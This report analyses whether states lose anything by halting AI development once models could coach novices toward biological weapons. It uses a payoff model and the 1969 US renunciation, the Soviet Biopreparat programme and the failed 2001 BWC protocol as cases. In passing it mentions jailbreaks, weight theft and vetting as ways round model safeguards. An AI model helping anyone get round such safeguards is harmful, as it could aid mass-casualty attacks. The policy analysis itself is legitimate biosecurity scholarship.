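# Do states gain from the AI capabilities that would help terrorists build mass-casualty weapons?

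## The claim that states lose little by halting

For most of the past century, few groups outside government had the staff or money to build effective biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which can kill very large numbers of people. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may weaken that barrier because they can explain published science to a beginner, help plan an experiment and suggest why it failed. Non-state uplift is the added ability to build a weapon that an AI system gives individuals or groups outside government. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

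Most of the worry concerns biology, because a living agent copies itself and a small release can grow into an epidemic. Researchers disagree about how much current AI systems would help an attacker. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to language models often reached expert level on computer-based biology tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds mixed evidence from laboratory work, where a lack of hands-on skill still holds beginners back.

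Some proposed international agreements would halt AI development when such uplift appears. They need a trigger capability, a measured AI ability whose appearance would set off an agreed response. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls this a "tripwire" and gives one of the more exact descriptions. His first tripwire is an AI model that can advise as well as a human expert, giving a person with a college education and some time and money, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators cannot test this directly, but they could set amateurs a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, give half of them the model, and see whether that half succeeds more often.

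The response to a trigger can be mild or severe. Under Karnofsky's scheme, a developer whose model meets the trigger must have protections in place, chiefly reliable refusal of dangerous requests and secure storage of the model, and must delay its work if they are not ready. A training halt goes further and stops the training of more capable AI models, as distinct from limiting who may use existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the draft treaties for a halt, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence.

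### Why rivals might agree

A halt would achieve little unless both the United States and China accepted it, and each would have to stop its own laboratories while trusting the other to do the same. Tying the halt to terrorism is meant to make this easier by appealing to a shared interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a widely discussed paper on AI and national security by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, holds that all nations want to limit what terrorists can do with AI. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The paper argues that a similar group with AI assistance could cause far greater harm, and a self-replicating biological agent would spread beyond the country where it was released.

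Some experts in both China and the United States agree on this point. Scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped to organise, as did Americans at Stanford and Johns Hopkins. They signed as individuals, so the statement is evidence of expert opinion but only weak evidence of governments' views. American and Chinese experts have also written essays on non-state actors as a common concern.

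The next step in the argument is that a government with its own virologists, weapons engineers and nuclear arsenal gains nothing from an AI tutor for beginners. In 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models might provide "novice uplift". Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes the company's safety lead, Johannes Heidecke, as more worried about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" than about new kinds of threat. A state that employs those experts can replicate such things without AI.

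The claim is attractive because, if both steps hold, a third follows. A state that gains nothing from a capability loses nothing by forgoing it and has no motive to keep developing it in secret. It also has little to fear if its rival cheats, since the rival would acquire only something that both already have. In the usual arms-control agreement, each side gives up a weapon it values, so each needs strong proof that the other has done the same. By this argument, an agreement to forgo help for novices could survive with weak inspection or none.

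The argument covers only states that already have experts and an arsenal. A government with neither might gain a good deal from the same AI tutor. This exception weakens the argument only a little, because a halt depends most on the consent of the states that train the most capable models, and the United States and China already have many biologists.

*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that states share an interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists, but it rejects a halt. It considers a moratorium in which states stop once tests reveal hazardous capabilities, and expects it to fail because militaries want "precisely these hazardous capabilities" and because each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. The paper argues instead for denying terrorists access. Developers would give advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, and would never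 publish the weights of any model as skilled as a virologist. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model; anyone with a copy can run it and remove its safeguards.) The paper says its measures "do not halt but stabilize progress".

So the best-known statement of the shared interest supports restricted access, in which a state or company keeps a capability and lets only vetted users reach it. A defender of the halt could reply that the judgment about militaries covers hazardous capabilities as a class, and that an army may well want AI that breaks into enemy computer networks but have no use for a beginner's guide to a known pathogen. The strength of this reply depends on how cleanly help for beginners can be separated from help for professionals.

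### Novices and experts

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished between the risks from large language models and those from biological design tools, and most later writing on the subject uses this distinction. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Sandbrink argued that large language models mainly lower the barrier to misuse by making existing knowledge available to more people, while biological design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm by letting people who are already skilled make something worse than was possible before.

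The barrier is partly knowledge and partly practical skill. A language model can combine many sources, explain the result at the reader's level and point out considerations that the reader did not know to ask about. Laboratory skill is harder to pass on. Sandbrink distinguishes kinds of "tacit knowledge", the know-how that scientists seldom write down. An AI assistant may be able to supply small, unpublished adjustments to a procedure that a person could put into words, and it may combine know-how from several fields that no single person has. It probably won't supply the muscle memory needed to handle equipment, at least until laboratory robots do that work. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist had a doctorate in virology and his biological programme still failed, which suggests how much the barrier has mattered.

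States might find biological weapons more attractive if AI design tools, which could raise the ceiling on the harm such weapons do, also made them more predictable. Sandbrink notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they did not store well and might have harmed friendly troops, and that Iraq never used its own. He called the risks from design tools largely speculative when he wrote, and the point about state interest is an inference from history about tools that did not yet exist.

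This distinction supports the claim that states lose little by halting, because it lets negotiators write the trigger around novices alone and leave out whatever an advanced state might want for itself. Karnofsky lists "basic" weapons production by a non-expert as one tripwire and, separately, AI that lifts several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023. A treaty could adopt the first and ignore the second. It could also exempt specialised design tools, since universities and companies train many of them separately on biological data. On this view, a state could stop training general-purpose models at the novice trigger and keep its best tools for vaccine research and defence.

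However, novices and experts use the same general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* attributes medical progress and misuse to the "same underlying capabilities", such as reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments. It says these could speed up drug discovery and improve vaccines, but also help people with minimal expertise to recreate known threats and assist highly skilled actors in making weapons. OpenAI has reason to stress the benefits of these models because it sells them, but admitting that the same abilities serve all these users does not help it sell its models.

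The two kinds of tool have also not stayed separate. Sandbrink expected that language models adapted to biological data might one day become the most powerful design tools, and that in the meantime language models would help beginners operate the specialised ones. The second prediction has begun to come true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that general-purpose AI agents can now run specialised biological tools for less skilled users. Agents that run these tools also save experts time.

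A halt stops a training run, and a single run produces all of a model's capabilities together. Suppose evaluators find that a model can coach an amateur through building a mass-casualty weapon, and this triggers the treaty's halt. Each state then forgoes everything the next model would have done for its biologists, hospitals, programmers and armed forces. A finance or defence ministry will consider all of these losses, even though the test measures only help for beginners.

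A second weakness in the claim is that states, too, run short of experts. This weakness would remain even if someone could build a model that helped only novices. Sandbrink observes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secrecy held back the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes. Karnofsky adds that working with AI could be easier and less risky for a secret project than recruiting top scientists, any of whom might talk. A tool that lets ten people of middling ability do the work of a hundred specialists has some value to a government that wants few people to know about its programme.

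The line between novice and expert is also blurry. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers, and that experts may use AI to move into neighbouring fields. This kind of uplift helps a terrorist with a degree as well as a military doctor or a vaccine researcher.

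None of this refutes the claim. The leading powers probably have no use for beginner's instructions, but that proves little about a halt, because they would lose much more than the instructions. Defenders of a halt have to show that the whole loss is small compared with the danger from terrorists, or that no measure with a smaller loss would remove most of the danger.

### A simple payoff model

The following model is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

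Let R be the expected loss from terrorism that a halt removes, V the state's own benefit from the capability, and s the share of R that restricted access removes, from 0 for a useless restriction to 1 for a perfect one. Take the halt as the zero point. Open release gives the state V and costs it R. Restricted access also gives it V, and leaves it with the part of the danger that the restrictions fail to stop, (1 − s)R. Keeping the capability under restricted access therefore beats a halt when V − (1 − s)R is greater than zero. That is the same as

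sR + V > R, or s > 1 − V/R.

With R = 10 and V = 4, restricted access beats halting if it removes more than 60 percent of the danger (s above 0.6). With V = 1, it has to remove more than 90 percent (s above 0.9). In its strongest form, the claim sets V at 0. Then s would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so a state that gains nothing from the capability can do no better than halt, however well it restricts access. Most of the dispute about the claim is therefore about V, which depends partly on how capabilities are bundled. If help for novices is worth 1 to a state but halting would also lose it 3 in medicine, software and defence, V should be set at 4.

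OpenAI's plan in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* shows how restricted access preserves V. The company commits to building "trusted-access" routes through which vetted institutions working in the public interest can use advanced biological capabilities that it would withhold from others. Those institutions keep the benefit. The remaining danger comes from theft of the weights, users who get past the vetting, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that bypass a model's refusals.

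Two sets of expert judgments give a rough idea of the real magnitudes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates what would follow if AI let an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti's model multiplies the number of people able to do this by the small fraction who would try, the chance of escaping detection, and the chance of starting an epidemic. In this scenario, the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. He equates that increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

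That is one candidate for R, though a very uncertain one. Righetti's central estimate of yearly deaths with AI help is 14,000, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000. The experts and forecasters who reviewed his work estimated 8,000. He left out larger groups and misuse by states, and including them would raise the estimate. But a single government would count mainly the harm to its own population, which would lower it.

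The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* provides one possible value for s. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but only to 0.4 percent if safeguards were also in place. Those safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, which gives an s of about 0.9.

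The estimate of 0.9 happens to equal the threshold in the example with V = 1, but it probably overstates the effect of restricted access. The safeguards included a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, which a state could also impose alongside a halt. Access limits alone would presumably achieve less. Expert opinion in this area has also shifted. Most of the participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. On the other hand, the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a laboratory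 trial of AI help.

The two estimates allow a crude calculation. If R is $100 billion a year and restricted access removes nine-tenths of it, a state prefers restricted access to halting whenever the capability is worth more than $10 billion a year to it. That threshold is high for a tutor that helps only beginners, but it looks low for a general-purpose model that also writes software and speeds up medical research, at least in a large economy. At the top of Righetti's range, R and the threshold would both be about twenty times larger.

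A halt begins only after somebody has trained a model that crosses the trigger. Terrorists could still exploit that model unless its owner locked it away or destroyed it, so some form of restricted access is necessary even under a halt. The halt itself therefore reduces R only by removing the additional danger from later, stronger models. The case for halting is weaker if the first model to cross the trigger would already help a terrorist about as much as any successor, and stronger if the successors would be much more dangerous.

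The analysis so far has left out rivals, and a rival may agree to halt and then continue in secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as a central obstacle because, without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden AI projects. Let p be the probability that the rival continues, and L the loss to a state that has halted while its rival has not. L corresponds to the rival's unilateral payoff, which is what a state gains by having a capability its rival lacks. Assume that a state that keeps the capability avoids L, that terrorists can exploit a leak in the rival's programme as easily as one at home, and that two leaky programmes do no more harm than one.

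A state that halts now expects to lose p × [L + (1 − s)R], because with probability p it suffers both the disadvantage and the leaks. A state that keeps the capability under restricted access expects V − (1 − s)R, as before. Keeping it is better when

s > 1 − (V + pL) / ((1 − p)R).

With R = 10, V = 1 and L = 2, modest suspicion moves the threshold a long way.

| Probability that the rival continues in secret | Restricted access beats a halt when s is above |
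|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0 |

At even odds of cheating, a state has as much reason to keep a capability worth 1 as it had to keep one worth 4 when it trusted its rival. At three to one, any restriction that works at all is better than a halt. This is because the state's own restraint no longer adds much safety, since the terrorists can get help from the other side. A secret programme might leak less than an open one. If it never leaked, the threshold at even odds would be 0.8 instead of 0.6, so suspicion would still be a reason to keep the capability, though a weaker one. Measures that make a hidden project harder lower p, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions one, a register of where all AI chips are.

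The strongest form of the claim also avoids this problem. If V and L are both zero, the threshold stays at 1 for every p below 1, so a state can halt without caring much whether its rival keeps its word. The problem returns if L is even slightly positive. Even if L is zero, a government that believes its rival would gain from the capability will act as though L were positive, and defence ministries have strong professional reasons to believe this.

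### Three questions for each case

Nobody can observe V, L or s directly, but governments have faced similar choices before, including recently over AI. In cases ranging from the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 to the US-China talks on AI in 2026, states gave up a dangerous capability, kept it but restricted access to it, or promised to give it up and then kept it. Three questions make these cases comparable.

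1. What would terrorists gain from the capability? The answer bears on R, and a case in which they would gain little cannot tell much about bargains that rest on fear of them.
2. What does the state gain from it, for biodefense, for weapons or for medicine? This is the evidence on V, and on the unilateral payoff wherever a rival might have gone without.
3. What limits did the state accept? A government that stopped the work altogether behaved as the claim predicts. One that barred outsiders and carried on itself put a value on the capability, whatever it said about the terrorists.

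## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the secret Soviet program

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War, and limit its work to defence. He asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the same weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Both countries had nuclear arsenals and many skilled biologists, so if such states gain little from weapons that terrorists might also want, both should have stopped.

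### What Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were worth

Nixon's decision began as a response to public criticism. American troops were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and protest against the war had increased criticism of chemical and biological weapons generally. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, expected the criticism to grow. In April 1969 he asked for an immediate review, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a set of summaries of the government's files. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints many of the papers and minutes that followed.

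The military made a modest case for keeping the weapons. When the National Security Council met on 18 November, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they were mainly useful for deterring an enemy from using similar ones. The United States measured its stocks in pounds, not tons. Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days. If the government closed the plant, reopening it would take two to three years. Wheeler thought the program was a cheap hedge against an enemy whose capabilities nobody could verify.

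Few others at the meeting agreed. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to incubate, that a reply in kind might take another two, and that nobody knew how the disease would spread. Laird said that biological weapons were not a deterrent. Some of the American agents were meant to make soldiers ill for several days without killing them, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, described these as "lethal to anyone without two nurses". According to his briefing paper for Nixon, every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured keeping only defensive research. Wheeler conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

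In the summer of 1969, before Nixon's decision, the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. According to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent his former colleague Kissinger studies that found the weapons risky and of little use to the United States. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* also lists a paper from that September on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war.

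Meselson's argument closest to the modern claim about AI was that a nuclear power weakens its own position by perfecting biological weapons. Few countries can afford a nuclear arsenal, which gives its owners a large advantage, but biological weapons are cheap, and a nuclear power that perfects them shows poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale. Officials had considered a version of this argument before Nixon took office. A draft policy paper from the Johnson administration, since published by the State Department, started from the hypothesis that the spread of lethal chemical and biological weapons to new states was against the national interest. It was meant to identify policies that would not encourage other countries to acquire them.

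It is hard to tell how much this argument influenced the decision in November 1969. The interagency options paper that Mauroni reprints gives three reasons against keeping lethal biological weapons: uncertain control over the area they would affect, their irrelevance to deterrence, and the limits they placed on American arms control policy. The spread of weapons to weaker countries is not among them. The weaker actors in Meselson's argument were states, and terrorists played almost no part in the discussion, so the decision cannot show that a shared fear of terrorism leads governments to give up a capability.

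Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons also suggests that the danger from weaker actors was not decisive. People called these weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb", and Wheeler reminded the meeting that Egypt had used them in Yemen, so fear of their spread should have counted against them as well as against biological weapons. Nixon kept the chemical arsenal anyway, because his advisers thought it deterred the Soviet Union and offered a reply short of nuclear war. In the same review, these officials gave up biological weapons, which they thought useless. This is good evidence that a state decides whether to renounce a weapon by its own estimate of the weapon's value.

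Renunciation also brought a political reward. Nixon wanted to appear as a peacemaker, and Wampler describes how Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff on an achievement that Nixon thought Lyndon Johnson could not have managed. A reward like this can be enough to persuade a government to give up a weapon that is worth almost nothing to it, but it probably would not have persuaded Nixon to give up the chemical arsenal.

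Nixon also allowed some biological research to continue. Kissinger's order putting the decision into effect, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, required an annual review of this research. The full text, which Mauroni reprints, limits the research to defence but allows scientists to study the offensive aspects they need to understand to defend against them. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, which are poisons made by living things, in February 1970. The Defense Department drew up plans to destroy its stocks, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax. But in 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had breached the president's order by keeping a small collection that included 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox virus.

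### A treaty that depends on purpose

Britain had proposed a convention against biological weapons in the summer of 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles on the day of his announcement. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to a separate ban on biological weapons, and the two superpowers settled on a text. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain became its depositaries, the governments that keep the official copies and receive other countries' ratifications.

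Kissinger had warned Nixon that the British draft provided for no on-site inspections and relied on UN bodies to investigate complaints. The final treaty is even weaker. It allows a state that suspects a violation to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. An attempt to add inspections failed in 2001.

The American government accepted this because it expected to lose little if others cheated. Nixon said publicly that his decisions would not leave the country vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who ignored such restraints. In the payoff model, this means he put L, the loss to a state whose rival continues in secret, close to zero.

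Article I of the treaty forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as a vaccine does. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. It does not list forbidden diseases or mention research.

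Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers agents that nobody knew of in 1972 and still allows medical work. A list of banned agents would have gone out of date as soon as scientists found or made a new one, and a ban on possessing dangerous microbes would have closed the laboratories that develop vaccines against them.

The drawback is that the same experiment can be lawful in one laboratory and part of an unlawful weapons programme in another. Suppose two laboratories expose vaccinated animals to the same bacterium, one to learn whether the vaccine protects people and the other to learn whether a weapon would defeat it. Their equipment, cultures and notebooks might be nearly identical, and an inspector cannot observe intent. Intent is easier to infer later, since a vaccine laboratory has no use for tons of a pathogen and a bomb designed to carry germs is hard to explain away. But a weapons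 programme can go on for years before it produces either.

American officials had struggled to separate offensive from defensive research in their own programme. In the autumn of 1969 the National Security Council's review group sent back the draft options paper and asked for a clearer distinction, according to a summary of decisions from the Nixon Library (2019). The revised paper treated the difference largely as one of emphasis. A defensive programme would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, and an offensive one on mass production and on turning agents into weapons. The paper acknowledged that even a purely defensive programme "inherently requires" some offensive work.

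American analysts had the same difficulty with the Soviet Union. In their 1969 estimate, which Mauroni also reprints, they reported that virtually all the earlier evidence had been consistent with public health work and defence. They had since begun to suspect a weapons programme, partly because military scientists were testing combinations of vaccines with little relevance to Soviet public health, and partly because the analysts could find no other satisfactory explanation for research on dispersing a toxin in the air. They could not estimate which agents the Soviet military had, or in what quantities. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, planned to open his briefing to Nixon by admitting that American knowledge of the subject was "very limited".

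Research that the BWC permits can also supply terrorists. In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans, and Wampler wrote at the time that the powder might have come from the American programme. The FBI later blamed Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his material and his skill from permitted work.

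### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

Soviet military scientists had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and Soviet leaders decided to expand this work at about the time they signed the BWC. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, which appeared to develop drugs and vaccines for civilians. It did some of this work, but most of its effort went into weapons research for the defence ministry. The disguise suited the BWC, which permits or bans work according to its purpose, because a large vaccine factory also needs microbes, fermentation tanks and people who know how to use them.

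By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people, and the whole Soviet programme, including the military's own institutes, employed perhaps 60,000. These numbers rest heavily on the testimony of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, and other specialists have questioned some of his claims. He described factories that could have produced hundreds of tons of anthrax a year in wartime. Soviet scientists also worked on strains meant to resist existing treatments. Even if Alibek exaggerated greatly, the Soviet programme was far larger than the American one Nixon had closed.

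In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped into the air from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the Urals, now called Yekaterinburg. The laboratory belonged to the defence ministry, not to Biopreparat. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials falsely blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals.

When the Carter administration asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the administration could not disprove it. No government took the matter to the Security Council. Several American scientists, including Meselson, thought the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city to investigate. The team established that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The release had killed dozens of people in a large city in peacetime, yet outsiders could not confirm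 its cause until 13 years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Better evidence about the programme as a whole came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it privately and were allowed to visit several Biopreparat sites in 1991. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted early in 1992 that the country had broken the convention, and in April he banned further offensive work. In May he acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Alibek moved to the United States later that year and supplied much of the detail. Foreign inspectors have never entered the main Russian military laboratories.

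### Why the Soviet programme grew

Former participants in the Soviet programme have often said that they believed the Americans were cheating. Wampler lists several grounds for suspicion: a retired head of the American programme had claimed in 1964 that biological weapons could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe, Nixon's order left room to study offensive uses, and the CIA's stock was later discovered. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that American agencies used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing secret programme. Alibek recalled that he believed in such a programme until December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found no sign of one.

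Part of this explanation does not fit the dates, because the Senate committee exposed the CIA's stock in 1975, after Biopreparat already existed. The false reports could have had an earlier effect, but only if they reached the right people and convinced them. Suspicion alone also cannot explain the expansion, since a government that considers a weapon worthless has little reason to copy it. Nixon had allowed for the possibility that Moscow would cheat, and he still ended the American weapons programme. Soviet leaders are unlikely to have employed tens of thousands of people in response to a supposed American programme unless they thought biological weapons could add to what their nuclear missiles gave them.

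In 1969 American analysts judged that the Soviet military probably doubted the usefulness of biological weapons in many battlefield situations because the effects were slow and unpredictable, which was also DuBridge's objection. The analysts did see possible uses in secret attacks, in the later stages of a general war, or for commanders whose forces were retreating.

By 1973 biologists had learned to cut and join genes, which changed the prospects for biological weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that the new methods would produce much better weapons. Soviet leaders were betting on what the weapons might become in ten or fifteen years, while Nixon's advisers had judged the weapons that existed in 1969.

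Ovchinnikov also wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics, which had not recovered from the influence of Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories Stalin had supported. Military money could pay for laboratories, equipment and staff that civilian scientists could not get. As the programme grew, its managers had careers and budgets to protect, and secrecy shielded them from critics. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who defected in 1978, recalled that the military thought the government could safely sign the BWC because, without international controls, nobody would know what the Soviet Union did afterwards.

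In Washington the institutional incentives favoured giving the weapons up. Laird considered chemical weapons necessary and complained that people who opposed biological weapons turned against chemical ones too, so dropping the biological weapons might help him save the chemical ones. Nixon proposed moving some biological research to the health department. He thought the government would still get the information it needed and the scientists would be happier.

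Of these explanations, expected military value best fits the timing of the Soviet decision, since the expansion closely followed the new genetics. Institutional interest probably better explains why the programme kept growing through the 1980s, when it had produced a great deal of research but no clear idea of when anyone would use the weapons. Belief in American cheating made the work easier to justify, especially to the people doing it.

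The two governments disagreed about what biological weapons were for and how much better they might become. Differences in scientific knowledge do not explain their opposite choices, since American analysts thought in 1969 that Soviet scientists understood the main agents well, partly from American publications. A negotiator therefore cannot infer from the technology alone that every major power will place little value on a capability. The Soviet signature on the BWC did not show how much Soviet leaders valued the weapons, either. Whether a government judges a capability by what it can do now or by what it might become matters for AI too. A government that agrees to a training halt gives up models that do not exist yet, and it may value them as generously as Soviet leaders valued the new genetics.

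The aftermath better supports the claim that states lose little by halting. The United States stopped and the Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades, yet nobody has shown that the United States lost anything by its restraint. This is some evidence that Nixon was right to put L near zero, but it is incomplete because the two countries never fought a war in which the Soviet weapons might have mattered, and because the United States had kept its defensive research and its nuclear arsenal.

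But Soviet cheating increased the danger from terrorists. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to make biological weapons faced unpaid salaries and the closure of their institutes. Western governments funded civilian research projects for them, partly to keep them from selling their knowledge to other states or to terrorists. By 2001 Wampler considered the programme's legacy at least as serious a problem as control of Russia's nuclear stockpile.

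## The rejected inspection protocol of 2001

The Soviet deception showed other governments how weak the BWC was without inspectors. So did Iraq, which had signed the treaty and then made biological weapons before the Gulf War of 1991. That year the member states asked a group of experts to study whether anyone could verify compliance, and in 1995 talks opened in Geneva on a legally binding addition to the treaty, known as the protocol. The Clinton administration supported the talks. On 25 July 2001, after more than 50 governments had spoken in favour of a draft, the new George W. Bush administration rejected it.

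The Bush administration still supported the ban on biological weapons but objected to the burden of inspections, which would fall largely on biodefense research and the drug industry. The BWC had not interfered with either. In the payoff model, inspections impose no burden and lower p, the probability that a rival continues in secret. American officials in 2001 thought that inspections would impose a considerable burden and hardly lower p.

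### What the draft would have required

Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, issued a compromise text of about 210 pages in March 2001. Under it, every member state would declare each year the facilities and activities that could most easily serve a weapons programme, including biodefense work, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit a random selection of the declared sites. If governments failed to resolve a question about a declaration by talking, inspectors could also visit to settle it.

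The draft made concessions to countries with many laboratories. According to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*, a state's chance of a random visit would rise with the number of facilities it declared, but the draft capped the visits any one state or site could receive. The draft also exempted many large drug companies from random visits at least until the protocol's first review, within five years of its taking effect.

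A state that suspected a breach could ask for an investigation at any site, declared or not, or at the scene of a suspicious outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk. A council of member states would vote on the request. During both visits and investigations, the hosts could use "managed access", negotiating with the inspectors over which rooms and records to show them. They could withhold commercial or military secrets, but had to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

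### Why the United States refused

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, gave his government's reasons for rejecting the protocol in a speech (U.S. State Department, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He first questioned whether the protocol would catch cheats. He said a government could divert almost any sizeable biological facility to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of such facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Their number and locations kept changing. States would therefore declare a rather arbitrary selection of them, and inspectors would visit a sample of that selection.

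As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 200 of them and receives five random visits a year. Each declared facility has a 1 in 40 chance of a visit in any year. A government that wanted to cheat would use one of the 9,800 undeclared facilities, which would receive no random visits. Mahley added that most visits would be to the countries with the most biotechnology, which he considered the least likely to cheat.

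He said American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not provide "useful, accurate, or complete information". They were probably pessimistic largely because whether an activity violates the BWC depends on its purpose, which inspectors cannot see.

Mahley then warned that inspections could expose American secrets. The United States described a larger biodefense programme than any other participant, so it had the most secrets at risk. If states declared only some of their biodefense work, a cheat could hide a weapons programme at sites it did not have to declare. If they declared all of it, Mahley said, the risk to sensitive American information would become "truly unbearable". He did not say which secrets he meant, but a government might reasonably fear that inspectors would learn which agents its vaccines could not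 stop.

Drug companies also had secrets, some of which would look unimportant to an outsider. A plant's capacity can show how large a market the company expects, and the layout of ordinary equipment can show why it produces more cheaply than its competitors. A company that used managed access to hide these details might appear to be hiding a weapon, and Mahley feared that commercial rivals or hostile governments would exploit that suspicion.

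He also complained that some governments wanted the Australia Group to dissolve once the protocol took effect. The group is an informal club of countries that coordinate controls on dangerous exports, and the United States would not give it up because it thought the group was working.

Mahley's two main objections are compatible, though they imply that inspectors would learn too little to expose a weapons programme and too much for a drug company's comfort. An inspector could learn the size of a tank, which a competitor could profit from knowing, without learning what the tank is for, which the inspector needs to know to enforce the treaty.

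### Drug companies and chemical companies

Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld during the Clinton years that the drug and biotechnology industries feared foreign governments would use inspections for industrial espionage. Their representatives still supported parts of the protocol. In August 2000, members of PhRMA, the main American drug industry association, published a joint paper with arms control specialists from the Federation of American Scientists. Both groups supported annual declarations, as well as investigations where there was evidence of a breach (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, 2000).

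The scientists and the industry disagreed about visits that did not require an accusation. The scientists considered these visits essential, while the industry thought their value did not outweigh the danger to company secrets and reputations. A slide presentation by Brown (2021), a US Commerce Department official, quotes two industry leaders who called them "low-threshold challenge inspections". The two groups also agreed on managed access, and wanted American law to let the managers of a private site, not the government, decide what inspectors could see.

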